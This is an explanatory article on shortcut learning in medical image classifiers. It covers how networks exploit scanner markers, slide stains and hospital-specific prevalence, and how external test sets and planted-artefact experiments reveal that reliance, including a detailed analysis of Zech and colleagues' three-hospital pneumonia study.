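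The American images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer as those with one, 2.6% against 1.2% in the training set. Tsue and colleagues attribute the result to this difference, but it may not be the whole explanation. Their counts for the American test images show that 43% of cancer images and 24% of the others had no marker. A rule based on that alone would have an AUC of only about 0.59. The network may have learned something from the markers' text or brightness too, or gained by combining several images from each exam. (The 0.59 is for single images and includes diagnostic exams, so the comparison is rough.)

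On the British exams in the same study, the network given only markers reached just 0.542, so markers were nearly useless as a clue there, though they were useful in the other country. In the British training set, images with a marker were slightly *more* likely to show cancer than those without, 20.4% against 17.7%.

The experiment shows that the markers carry information about cancer that a network can extract, but not how much a network would use them if the images also included the breast. Tsue and colleagues sensibly erased everything outside the breast before training their main classifiers, so they had no classifier trained on both for comparison.

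### Stain on a tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope, and many hospitals now scan the slides. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public collection of these scans from many institutions. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise which institution had sent each slide. For six types of cancer, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Networks given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the image networks' performance.

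Each step in preparing and scanning a slide can leave traces that identify the hospital. Hospitals may freeze tissue or preserve it in formalin, stain slides for different lengths of time or with different formulas, and use scanners with different calibration and file compression. Standard methods for evening out the colours helped only a little, and the average AUC for recognising the institution stayed above 0.85 with every method and every cancer.

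To find out whether this affected other predictions, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours, splitting the data in two ways. In the usual split, slides from the same institution appeared in both the training and test sets. In the other, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, all the slides from one institution went into the same set. Keeping institutions apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they could predict under the usual split.

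The losses were very uneven:

| Prediction | Institutions mixed | Institutions kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, bowel cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucinous type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Accuracy did not differ for the grade of head and neck tumours or for HER2 status in breast cancer (whether the tumour makes a particular growth receptor). Pathologists can see grade in the tissue, so a network has a better clue to it than the stain. Patients' ancestry varies widely between hospitals because hospitals serve different neighbourhoods, so the stain is a good clue to ancestry. Ancestry has some links with the biology of breast tumours, but the fall to 0.507, about the level of guessing, suggests that the network had learned hardly any of them.

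The University of Chicago's slides allow a more direct check, because it was the only contributor to the breast cancer slides with a majority of patients of African ancestry. Networks trained with its slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained without them. This is consistent with the networks having learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry, although the check includes only three patients of European ancestry.

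A drop in performance under preserved-site cross-validation does not prove that a classifier relied on stain. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that keeping institutions apart can also hide a true biological association found at only one of them, and that scanning, compression and differences between patients may account for part of the losses.

Pathology has since moved towards foundation models, large general-purpose networks trained on many slides and then adapted to particular tasks, but these models have the same problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) took the samples that each model represented as most similar to a given tissue sample, and compared how often they shared its cancer type with how often they shared its medical centre. In every model tested, samples from the same centre had a substantial and significant confounding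 influence.

### What a network can detect and what it uses

A network can identify a hospital from its stain without using that stain to make a diagnosis. The two are easy to confuse because the most striking demonstrations show only what networks can detect.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. According to ZME Science, the networks were right 63% of the time about beans and 73% about beer, though interpreting these accuracies requires knowing how many patients avoid each. Since beans presumably leave no trace in the knee, the images must contain other clues that correlate with diet. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. Some of the clues may not be artefacts, because men's and women's knees differ and their drinking habits may too.

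Hill and colleagues trained these networks to predict diet, so the networks had to use whatever in the images correlated with diet. The study shows that the images contain such clues and that a network can find them, but not that a network trained to diagnose arthritis would use them. It would do so only if the clues also correlated with arthritis in the training data and added information beyond what is visible in the joint itself.

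A diagnostic network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer, give more direct evidence of reliance on artefacts. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same structure on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Features from the network trained on everyday photographs identified a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. Features from the network trained to recognise cancer types on these slides did so with more than 86% accuracy, although it had not been trained to identify institutions.

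Being able to identify the scanner from a network's features does not show that the network uses that information to classify images. Suppose a network reduces each image to two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its cancer score is $h_1$. If $h_2$ differs between scanners and $h_1$ does not, the features identify the scanner with perfect accuracy, yet swapping scanners would leave every cancer score unchanged. More generally, if a change of scanner shifts the features by $\delta$ and the cancer score weights them by $w$, the score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, which can be zero however large $\delta$ is.

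Tsue and colleagues faced this problem with mammograms from two scanner models. A network trained to identify the scanner from the images did so with an AUC of 0.978, and a simple classifier using the cancer network's features did so with an AUC of 0.680. They infer from this that the cancer network used information about the scanner, but it could equally have encoded that information without using it.

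Their other check is better evidence. Cancer was more common among exams from the newer scanner, so a network relying on the scanner would do well at telling newer-scanner cancers from older-scanner healthy exams, and worse at telling older-scanner cancers from newer-scanner healthy exams. The AUC did differ in that direction, by 0.083 on the American data and 0.102 on the British. (The American figure depends on just 14 cancers from the older scanner.)

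The same check gave a much clearer result for country. In the test data, 31.4% of the British screening exams showed cancer, against 0.9% of the American ones, because the British set had been enriched with cancers. A cancer network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British, but 0.945 on the two combined. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox. In about 77% of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in the combined set, the ill patient was British and the healthy one American. A network can rank more of those pairs correctly by giving every British exam a higher score, without detecting cancer any better.

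The AUC for British cancers against American healthy exams was 0.367 higher than for American cancers against British healthy exams. When Tsue and colleagues sampled cancers and healthy exams equally from both countries during training, the difference shrank to 0.092. The AUC also rose within each country, to 0.861 and 0.918, while the AUC for both countries combined fell to 0.920. These results are hard to explain unless the original network had been using an exam's country to predict cancer.

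Another way to test whether a classifier uses an artefact is to change the image and see whether the output changes. *RoentMod*, a 2026 tool, adds the signs of one disease to a chest X-ray without any findings. In the tests, this also raised existing classifiers' predictions for other diseases. The clue here is a second disease rather than an artefact, but the logic is the same. *Mask of Truth* covers parts of the image instead. Its chest X-ray results gave strong evidence that networks rely on irrelevant regions. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the scores showed no sign of shortcuts, but the paper warns that reliance can stay hidden there, because a network can look at the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature.

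### What probing MedCLIP establishes

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained on chest X-rays and medical text together. They froze its image-reading part and trained 17 probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict disease from the features at successive depths. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with a chest drain, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among patients without.

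Pedersen and colleagues see signs of shortcut learning in their results, but the difference in AUC is weak evidence for it. Their counts suggest that each AUC was calculated by comparing ill and healthy patients within one group, where either all patients had a drain or none did. A classifier that relied only on drains could not tell these patients apart, so it would score about 0.5 in both groups.

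They also measured confidence, meaning how far a probe's output was from 0.5. From the thirteenth block of the network onwards, confidence differed between the groups, and among patients without pneumothorax it was higher for those with a drain. This resembles what earlier researchers saw when they added a small coloured square to the images. But distance from 0.5 does not show whether the drain moved the output towards pneumothorax or away from it.

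The study's results are consistent with reliance on drains but do not establish it, because nobody removed a drain from an image or reversed the link between drains and pneumothorax. The study also does not measure how detectable drains are, since the probes' task was to find disease. Any reliance might have arisen in the new probes rather than in MedCLIP itself. Some drain labels were also wrong. Software had produced the labels for patients without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, they found drains in three that the software had labelled as drain-free. For pneumothorax in PadChest, the test set had only four positive cases from one of the two scanner makers. Pedersen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the results.

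### Clues that carry real diagnostic information

Ink and stain are easy cases, because nobody wants a diagnosis to depend on them. Age is less clear, because an enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a patient's age, which shows in the bones, changes the probability of having one. But age is not a sign of an enlarged heart, and an old patient's heart may be normal.

Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. Using age is appropriate if developers want a classifier to estimate a patient's overall risk, but it is a shortcut if they want the classifier to report what the heart looks like. The distinction matters to the doctor reading the output, as an example with portable X-ray machines shows.

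Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia. Being X-rayed in bed triples the odds of pneumonia, because the sickest patients cannot walk to the X-ray room, and a shadow on the lungs doubles them. For a patient with the shadow who was X-rayed in bed, the probability of pneumonia is 33% based on the shadow alone and 60% based on both. If the classifier uses both and outputs 60%, a doctor who thinks this figure is based only on the lungs may adjust for the bed again and arrive at 82%.

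The clues also differ in how well they hold at other hospitals. Hearts tend to enlarge with age in most places, for biological reasons. The link between portable machines and pneumonia depends on how a hospital uses its machines, and it would vanish at a hospital that used portable machines for every patient. Sex can be either kind of clue. Some diseases are more common in one sex, but in the atelectasis experiment the link existed only because Juodelyte and colleagues had selected the images to create it.

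Removing an informative clue can also worsen a classifier's performance on some exams. In the mammography study, 0.9% of American women's routine screening exams showed cancer, compared with 10.2% of their diagnostic exams, so a doctor would rightly be more worried about a woman who had come for a diagnostic exam. When Tsue and colleagues left the diagnostic exams out of training to stop the network from using exam type, its AUC on American screening exams rose from 0.861 to 0.882, but its AUC on diagnostic exams fell from 0.862 to 0.809.

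## Why a second dataset for the same diagnosis can expose the reliance

Testing a classifier on another hospital's images can expose its reliance on an artefact that nobody has identified. If the second hospital has different machines and habits, a rule that depends on those of the first will probably stop working, and the score will fall. Researchers can also edit a suspected artefact, such as ink or a view marker, out of the images and see whether the output changes, but they have to think of the artefact first.

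### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind the test has four premises:

1. The internal test set has the same link between artefact and disease as the training set.
2. The classifier uses that link.
3. In the second dataset the link is absent, weaker or reversed.
4. The task and the signs of disease are the same in both datasets.

If all four are true, the classifier should score lower on the second dataset than on the internal test.

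Testers have to reason in the opposite direction, because they observe the fall in the score and want to know whether premise 2 is true. Reliance on an artefact would lower the score, but other things can too, so the argument needs premise 4 to exclude them.

To see how, suppose that a classifier's output depends only on certain features of the image, $V$, and that these features have the same distribution among ill patients at both hospitals, and likewise among healthy patients:

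$$P_s(V\mid Y)=P_t(V\mid Y)$$

If the features a classifier uses have the same distribution at both hospitals among ill patients, and also among healthy patients, then its outputs for each group have the same distribution too. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC must therefore be the same at both hospitals, apart from sampling noise. (Lipton and colleagues used this reasoning for label shift, but they needed the whole image to keep its distribution within each group, not just the features the classifier uses.) So if the AUC differs by more than chance would explain, the classifier must use at least one feature whose distribution among the ill or the healthy has changed. If the signs of disease have not changed, it must be using something other than those signs.

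The fall alone is not enough to identify that "something else", which could be an artefact, such as a scanner's noise, or a characteristic of the patients, such as their age.

### Four hospitals

Suppose half the patients at each of four hospitals have a disease. A true sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung, appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at every hospital. An artefact, such as a technician's marker, appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at hospital 1. Among patients with the same disease status, the marker and the shadow are independent.

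The best classifier for hospital 1 adds up the evidence from both as log-odds:

$$\text{marker: } \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20 \qquad\qquad \text{shadow: } \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.39$$

A marker adds 2.20 to the log-odds of disease, and its absence subtracts 2.20. A shadow adds 1.39, and its absence subtracts 1.39. A patient with a marker but no shadow therefore has log-odds of 0.81, or a 69% probability of disease, while a patient with a shadow but no marker has a 31% probability. With a threshold of 50%, the shadow never changes the classification, so the classifier flags exactly the patients who have a marker.

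At the other hospitals the shadow is as informative as before, but technicians use the marker differently:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, if ill | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Marker, if healthy | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Classifier using both: accuracy | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Classifier using both: AUC | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Classifier using only the shadow: accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
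| Classifier using only the shadow: AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The AUCs come from comparing one random ill patient with one random healthy patient. Let $a$ be the share of ill patients with a marker, and $1-a$ the share of healthy patients with one. With probability $a^2$ only the ill patient has the marker, and the classifier ranks the pair correctly. With probability $2a(1-a)$ both have it or neither does, and the shadow decides, with an AUC of 0.80. In the remaining pairs only the healthy patient has the marker, and the ranking is wrong. So

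$$\text{AUC} = a^2 + 0.8\cdot 2a(1-a)$$

which gives 0.954, 0.65 and 0.154 for the first three hospitals.

The internal test at hospital 1 ranks the worse classifier first. A developer who had to choose between the two would pick the one that does no better than a coin toss at hospital 2, at least at the threshold it came with. (Its AUC there is above 0.5 because the shadow still counts for something, but even the best possible threshold would raise its accuracy only to 65%.)

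At hospital 3 the classifier does far worse than guessing. Fainter signs of disease or random errors in the labels push an AUC towards 0.5 but not below it, so an AUC clearly below 0.5 on a real second dataset suggests that the classifier uses something whose link with the disease has reversed.

The classifier's performance does not fall at hospital 4, because the technicians there have the same habit as those at hospital 1. The classifier still relies on the marker just as much, but an external test at hospital 4 would not reveal this.

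The evidence of reliance is the gap between the internal and external scores, and the external score need not be low. Suppose a fifth hospital uses the marker on 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier that uses both the marker and the shadow has an AUC of 0.83 there, while the one that uses only the shadow has 0.80. Someone who looked only at the external scores would again choose the wrong classifier, but its fall from 0.95 to 0.83 is a reason to suspect it.

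Suppose a sixth hospital does not use markers. The classifier subtracts 2.20 from every patient's score, so the shadow alone determines the ranking, and the AUC is 0.80, the same as the better classifier's. As before, the only sign in the AUC that the classifier relies on markers is the fall from 0.95. But no patient's output reaches 50%, so the classifier flags nobody and its accuracy is 50%.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem. If the marker at hospital 1 had appeared on only 70% of ill patients' images and 30% of healthy patients' images, its weight would be 0.85, less than the shadow's 1.39. The classifier's decision would then always follow the shadow, and accuracy would be 80% at any hospital, however its technicians used markers. The AUC would still fall, from 0.86 at hospital 1 to 0.80 at hospital 2, and to 0.74 at a hospital where the marker appeared on 30% of ill patients'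 images and 70% of healthy patients' images.

### Which premises a tester can check

| Premise | Can a tester check it? | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The internal test shares the link | Yes | The internal score is already lower, so the gap shrinks |
| 2. The classifier uses the link | Not from the internal score | There is no fall on this account |
| 3. The link differs in the second dataset | Only for artefacts that somebody can name and count | There may be no fall, although the classifier relies on the artefact |
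| 4. The task and the signs of disease are the same | In part | The score can fall although the classifier relies on no artefact |

Premise 1 is the easiest to satisfy, because a random split by patient makes it true apart from sampling noise. It can fail if the developers take their internal test set from a later year, after the hospital has changed its machines. Some of the classifier's reliance on artefacts would then lower the internal score too, so a small gap between the internal and external scores would be less reassuring.

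To check premise 3, a tester can count how many ill and healthy patients have the artefact in each dataset. This is feasible for chest drains or markers, though somebody has to look at the images. Testers can't count artefacts that nobody has thought of, and a test that doesn't require naming an artefact in advance is most useful for those. Often the best a tester can do is choose a second hospital that differs in as many ways as possible, which makes premise 3 more likely to hold but puts premise 4 at risk.

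To check premise 4, testers can compare the label definitions and have the same radiologists read films from both hospitals. They can also train a classifier on the second hospital's images to see what score is achievable there. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) uses such a classifier as an informal upper bound, and treats the gap between its score and that of an ordinary classifier trained elsewhere as a rough measure of how distinct the site is. If the local classifier does no better than the imported one, the second hospital's cases may be harder. If it does better, the result is ambiguous, because the local classifier will also learn any misleading links in its own data, as Zhang and colleagues warn.

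The test is meant to find out whether premise 2 is true, so independent evidence for it is valuable. Many researchers look for this evidence in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and become suspicious if the highlighted areas lie outside the lungs. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found this unreliable. They trained networks to disregard everything outside the regions that experts had marked as relevant, which improved performance on data with a different distribution. But on real medical images, a map's agreement with the experts' marks was not strongly related to how well the network generalised.

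More recent audit methods try to measure reliance directly. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tested one by inserting a synthetic "microscope" artefact into varying shares of one class in ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin conditions. The trained models relied on the artefact to different degrees, which a good audit should detect. The paper also added a timestamp to some of the audit images that already had the microscope. No training image had contained a timestamp, so the paper took its correct importance to be zero in the models' last two layers. An audit that blamed the timestamp would have confused it with the microscope that appeared alongside it. A tester has the same difficulty separating the effects of artefacts when a score falls at a hospital where several have changed together.

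### Experiments that break the link on purpose

With data from real hospitals, premises 3 and 4 are always somewhat doubtful. Researchers can make them much less doubtful by creating the link themselves in the training images and breaking it in the test images.

In the simplest version, Viviano and colleagues trained a network to tell whether pictures they had drawn contained one cross or two. Every training picture also had a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. They swapped the corners in the validation pictures, and the AUC was 0. Networks trained with everything but the crosses scrambled did generalise, so the task itself was learnable.

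Zhang and colleagues built a less extreme version with intensive care records instead of images. They added a yes-or-no feature that, in one setting, matched the outcome for 100, 90 and 80% of patients at the three training sites, 50% at the validation site and 10% at the test site. These proportions are very close to those at hospitals 1, 2 and 3 above. They then compared ordinary training with methods designed to find patterns common to all the training sites. The latter improved results somewhat, but only when the misleading link was strong.

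*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) reports an early set of experiments with chest X-rays. The main dataset covered 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one large hospital, and the task was to identify those with congestive heart failure. At least two clinicians had judged each patient from the chart and the X-ray, so the labels were better than those that software extracts from reports.

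Jabbour and colleagues first checked which attributes a network could detect. In these patients it identified sex with an AUC of 0.96, obesity with 0.91 and a pacemaker with 0.97, but age with only 0.72 and race with 0.66. They then selected training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. When the attribute was sex, for example, every training patient with heart failure was a woman and every one without it was a man. The test set had no link between the diagnosis and any of the attributes. For comparison, they trained a second network on about as many patients, selected so that the attribute and the diagnosis were not linked.

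They repeated this on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with pneumonia as the diagnosis. For sex, the AUCs on the test sets without a link were:

| Patients | Diagnosis | Trained without the link | Trained with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Both networks in each row were tested on the same patients, so harder cases cannot explain the difference. They could explain it in the usual comparison between an internal and an external score, because the patients change as well.

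Among the respiratory failure patients, the loss was significant for sex, obesity and race, but not for age (p = 0.20) or pacemakers (p = 0.70). The pacemaker result is surprising, given how easily a network could detect one, but it probably means little because the test set had only 111 patients and the skewed training set contained only about 40 with heart failure.

A lower AUC could also have a different explanation here. A network that has never seen a man with heart failure may not know what heart failure looks like in men, which is a problem of missing examples rather than of a shortcut. Jabbour and colleagues have better evidence that the network was using sex. They took its heart failure outputs on the test set, where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and measured how well those outputs separated women from men. The AUC was 0.92. The same outputs separated patients with heart failure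 from the others with an AUC of only 0.59. (This comes from a separate comparison in the paper, which is presumably why it is not the 0.66 in the table.)

Selecting patients changes other things about the training set too, as Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge. So they ran another experiment in which the patients stayed the same. They smoothed every X-ray slightly, using one strength of filter for patients with heart failure and another for the rest, and tried three pairs of filters that were increasingly easy to tell apart:

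| Pair of filters | AUC for telling the filters apart | Heart failure AUC, starting from everyday photographs | Heart failure AUC, starting from chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

A network trained without the link scored 0.82. The right-hand column, for networks that had first trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, is the more informative one. With the hard pair these networks lost nothing, although the filter matched the diagnosis perfectly in training. A perfect link is therefore not sufficient for premise 2, at least when the artefact is hard to detect and the network already knows its way around a chest X-ray. (The paper reports no significant loss for the hard pair, with p = 0.23. That is difficult to square with the 0.62 in the middle column, so the significance test may refer to different training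 runs.)

Jabbour and colleagues say that a skewed training set does not always hurt performance, since a clue such as age may be correlated with pneumonia at another hospital too.

### What the second dataset has to contain

A dataset can lack the link between artefact and diagnosis in two ways. The artefact may be equally common among healthy and ill patients, as at hospital 2, or it may not appear at all, as at the hospital without markers. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested both cases in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, and added an external test. The paper is mainly about a remedy, but its results for ordinary training show how much the choice of test data matters.

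Boland and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 CheXpert images, half of them from patients with the condition. They planted one of three artefacts so that it matched the label perfectly: faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. A network trained on the original images served as the baseline. The AUCs were:

| Planted in training | Artefact equally common in ill and healthy | No artefact | External test on MIMIC-CXR |
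|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Noise | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Square, fixed place | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Square, random place | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The results in the bottom row resemble those in the four-hospital example. When squares appeared on images of both ill and healthy patients, they misled the network and its AUC was 0.55. Without squares, the network relied on what it had learned about the disease and reached 0.70, not far below the baseline. Its external score of 0.69 was also close to the baseline's 0.74. A hospital that saw only this external score might think the network was a slightly mediocre pneumothorax detector and not realise that any small square could mislead it.

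The network trained with noise did no better than guessing even on clean images, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about pneumothorax. Noise is probably so easy to detect that training with it put almost no pressure on the network to learn anything harder.

Perfect links are rare in practice, so Boland and colleagues also weakened them. They measured the network's sensitivity among ill patients whose images fitted the pattern in training, and subtracted its sensitivity among ill patients whose images broke it:

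| Strength of the link in training | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| No link (baseline) | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A difference of 1.00 means the network identified every ill patient who fitted the pattern and missed every one who did not. Even at 75%, the fixed square lowered sensitivity by 39 percentage points for patients who broke the pattern. An overall score on a second dataset averages over both groups, so it can look tolerable even when the network does very badly on one of them.

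Reversing the link between a confounder and the disease is a harsher test than removing it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compare methods for preventing shortcuts by testing each network on three versions of the same data. The misleading link holds in 95% of the training images. The first version is the dataset's ordinary test set, the second has no link, and the third has a link as strong as in training but reversed.

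With pleural effusion as the disease and sex as the confounder, a network with ordinary training had AUCs of 0.79, 0.79 and 0.46 on the three CheXpert test sets. Nobody could have guessed from the first two that the third would be below chance. There was one clue, because a network whose training images Müller and Berens had rebalanced to weaken the link scored 0.88 on both of the first two sets, but a tester with a single classifier would not have had that figure. (The networks also had to predict sex as a second task, which forced them to represent it and may have made the problem worse than usual.)

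Their experiment with retinal scans resembles the hospital without markers even more closely. They filtered some of the training scans to imitate noise from the machine, and linked the filter to drusen, small deposits under the retina. On the ordinary test set, where no scan had the filter, the AUC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the filter was equally common in scans with and without drusen, and to 0.74 when the link was reversed, though the last figure varied a good deal between training runs. At a second hospital whose scanner never produced this noise, the network would have seemed close to perfect.

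Researchers cannot arrange external datasets like this, and those datasets also differ from the training data in other ways. In Boland and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, the baseline lost only 0.02 between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so nearly all of the shortfall in the other networks came from the artefacts. In their skin experiment, however, a baseline trained on 1,120 photographs with no planted artefacts had an AUC of 0.81 on clean images from the same source, but only 0.68 on Fitzpatrick17k, another collection of skin images. The network trained with noise scored almost as much as the baseline on Fitzpatrick17k, at 0.65, but had scored only 0.50 on clean images from its own source.

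These figures are imprecise because the Fitzpatrick17k test had only 138 images. Still, the external test hardly distinguished a network that had learned to detect noise from one that had not. Comparison with the baseline revealed this, but developers who train on a real hospital's images do not have a copy of those images without the artefacts.

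## Pneumonia detection across three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues also had no artefact-free copies of their images. To see what a network relied on, they trained networks on radiographs from two hospitals together, varied how well a radiograph's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, and tested the networks on radiographs from a third source.

When Zech and colleagues published their study in 2018, nobody, to their knowledge, had checked whether networks for reading radiographs worked as well at other hospitals. *CheXNet* (2017) had reported a network that beat the average radiologist at detecting pneumonia after training on ChestX-ray14, a collection from the NIH Clinical Center. Zech and colleagues reproduced this network, trained versions of it on radiographs from other hospitals, and compared how well the networks scored at the hospitals they were trained on and at others.

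### Three sources and their pneumonia rates

They used 158,323 frontal radiographs:

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai Hospital | Indiana network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Average age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Source of the labels | Software | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | People reading the reports |

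Zech and colleagues give two reasons why pneumonia was so common at Mount Sinai. Most of the hospital's films came from portable machines and showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas every Indiana film showed an outpatient. The labelling rule was also more liberal, because a Mount Sinai film counted as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

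Mistakes by the labelling software probably matter less. In the preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the software found 34 of the 41 reports that a person had marked as pneumonia and cleared 74 of the other 81. At those error rates, the missed cases and the false ones nearly cancel out, and the true share of positive reports would be about 34% as well. But roughly one positive label in six would be wrong. (With only 122 reports, all of this is approximate.)

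### The five comparisons

The researchers trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. They tested them on held-out films from those two hospitals (22,062 from NIH and 8,388 from Mount Sinai) and on all the Indiana films. This gives five comparisons between an internal and an external AUC, shown here with 95% confidence intervals:

| Trained on | Internal AUC | Tested at | External AUC | Gap | P value |
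|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Mount Sinai | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.055 | <0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Indiana | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | 0.025 | 0.580 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | NIH | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.085 | <0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | Indiana | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | 0.046 | 0.273 |
| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | Indiana | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) | 0.116 | 0.001 |

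Three of the five falls were statistically significant. The other two were at Indiana, where only 39 films showed pneumonia, so each AUC could be off by about 0.08 in either direction. The fall of 0.046 there is almost as large as the fall of 0.055 that was significant at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues call these two networks' performance at Indiana "equivalent" in their abstract, which is too strong because the test was too small to detect falls of this size. A calculation beforehand would have shown how many positive cases it needed.

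The significant falls in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai are hard to attribute to artefacts, because the patients, machines and labelling rules all changed together. Comparing each network with a locally trained one, as Zech and colleagues did, helps a little. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai X-rays to 0.717 on NIH X-rays, but the network trained on NIH X-rays reached only 0.750 on them. So perhaps 0.05 of the fall came from the NIH X-rays being harder to classify or having noisier labels, and about 0.03 from the network having been trained at a different hospital.

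In the other direction, the gap makes the NIH network look better than it was. It lost only 0.055 on moving to Mount Sinai, but its score there was 0.107 below that of the local network. (Some of that 0.107 may come from the local network's own shortcuts.)

The output probabilities degraded far more than the rankings. The calibration slope measures how much the observed frequency of disease rises as the predicted probability rises, and it should be 1. It was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH films and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai films. One would expect this when the disease is almost thirty times as common at one hospital as at the other, even if neither network relied on an artefact.

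### Why the pooled network scored 0.931

The network trained on films from both hospitals had by far the highest internal AUC, 0.931, but that figure is for the two hospitals' test films combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Tsue and colleagues later found the same pattern in British and American mammograms.

After reviewers outside the team saw the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a baseline that did not use the image. It ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, because pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai. Its AUC on the mixed test set was 0.861.

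A value close to this follows from the sizes of the test sets and the prevalences. With 34.2% of 8,388 films positive, Mount Sinai contributes about 2,870 ill patients' films and 5,520 healthy ones. With 1.2% of 22,062 positive, NIH contributes about 265 and 21,800. AUC depends on pairs of one ill and one healthy film, and most of these pairs consist of an ill film from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH:

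| Ill film from | Healthy film from | Share of pairs | AUC, hospital alone | AUC, hospital first, then the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.857 | 0.929 |

Ranking by hospital gets the first kind of pair right every time, the last kind wrong every time, and amounts to a coin toss for the rest. The average is 0.857. (The published accuracy figures imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test films were positive, slightly more than in the whole collection. With 36%, the result is 0.860.)

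The last column describes a hypothetical network that always ranks Mount Sinai films above NIH films and ranks films within each hospital as well as the real network did. It would score 0.929, or 0.931 with the adjusted prevalence. The real network's 0.931 is therefore about what a network would score by identifying the hospital perfectly and being mediocre at detecting pneumonia.

The published AUCs also allow a check on whether the real network behaved like this. To produce its overall AUC, the pooled network must have correctly ranked at least 98% of the pairs in the first row, which combine an ill film from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. The same arithmetic gives about 80% for the network trained only at NIH and about 90% for the one trained only at Mount Sinai. All three were tested on the same films, so differences between the patients cannot explain the improvement. The pooled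 network was also not much better at detecting pneumonia, since within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there.

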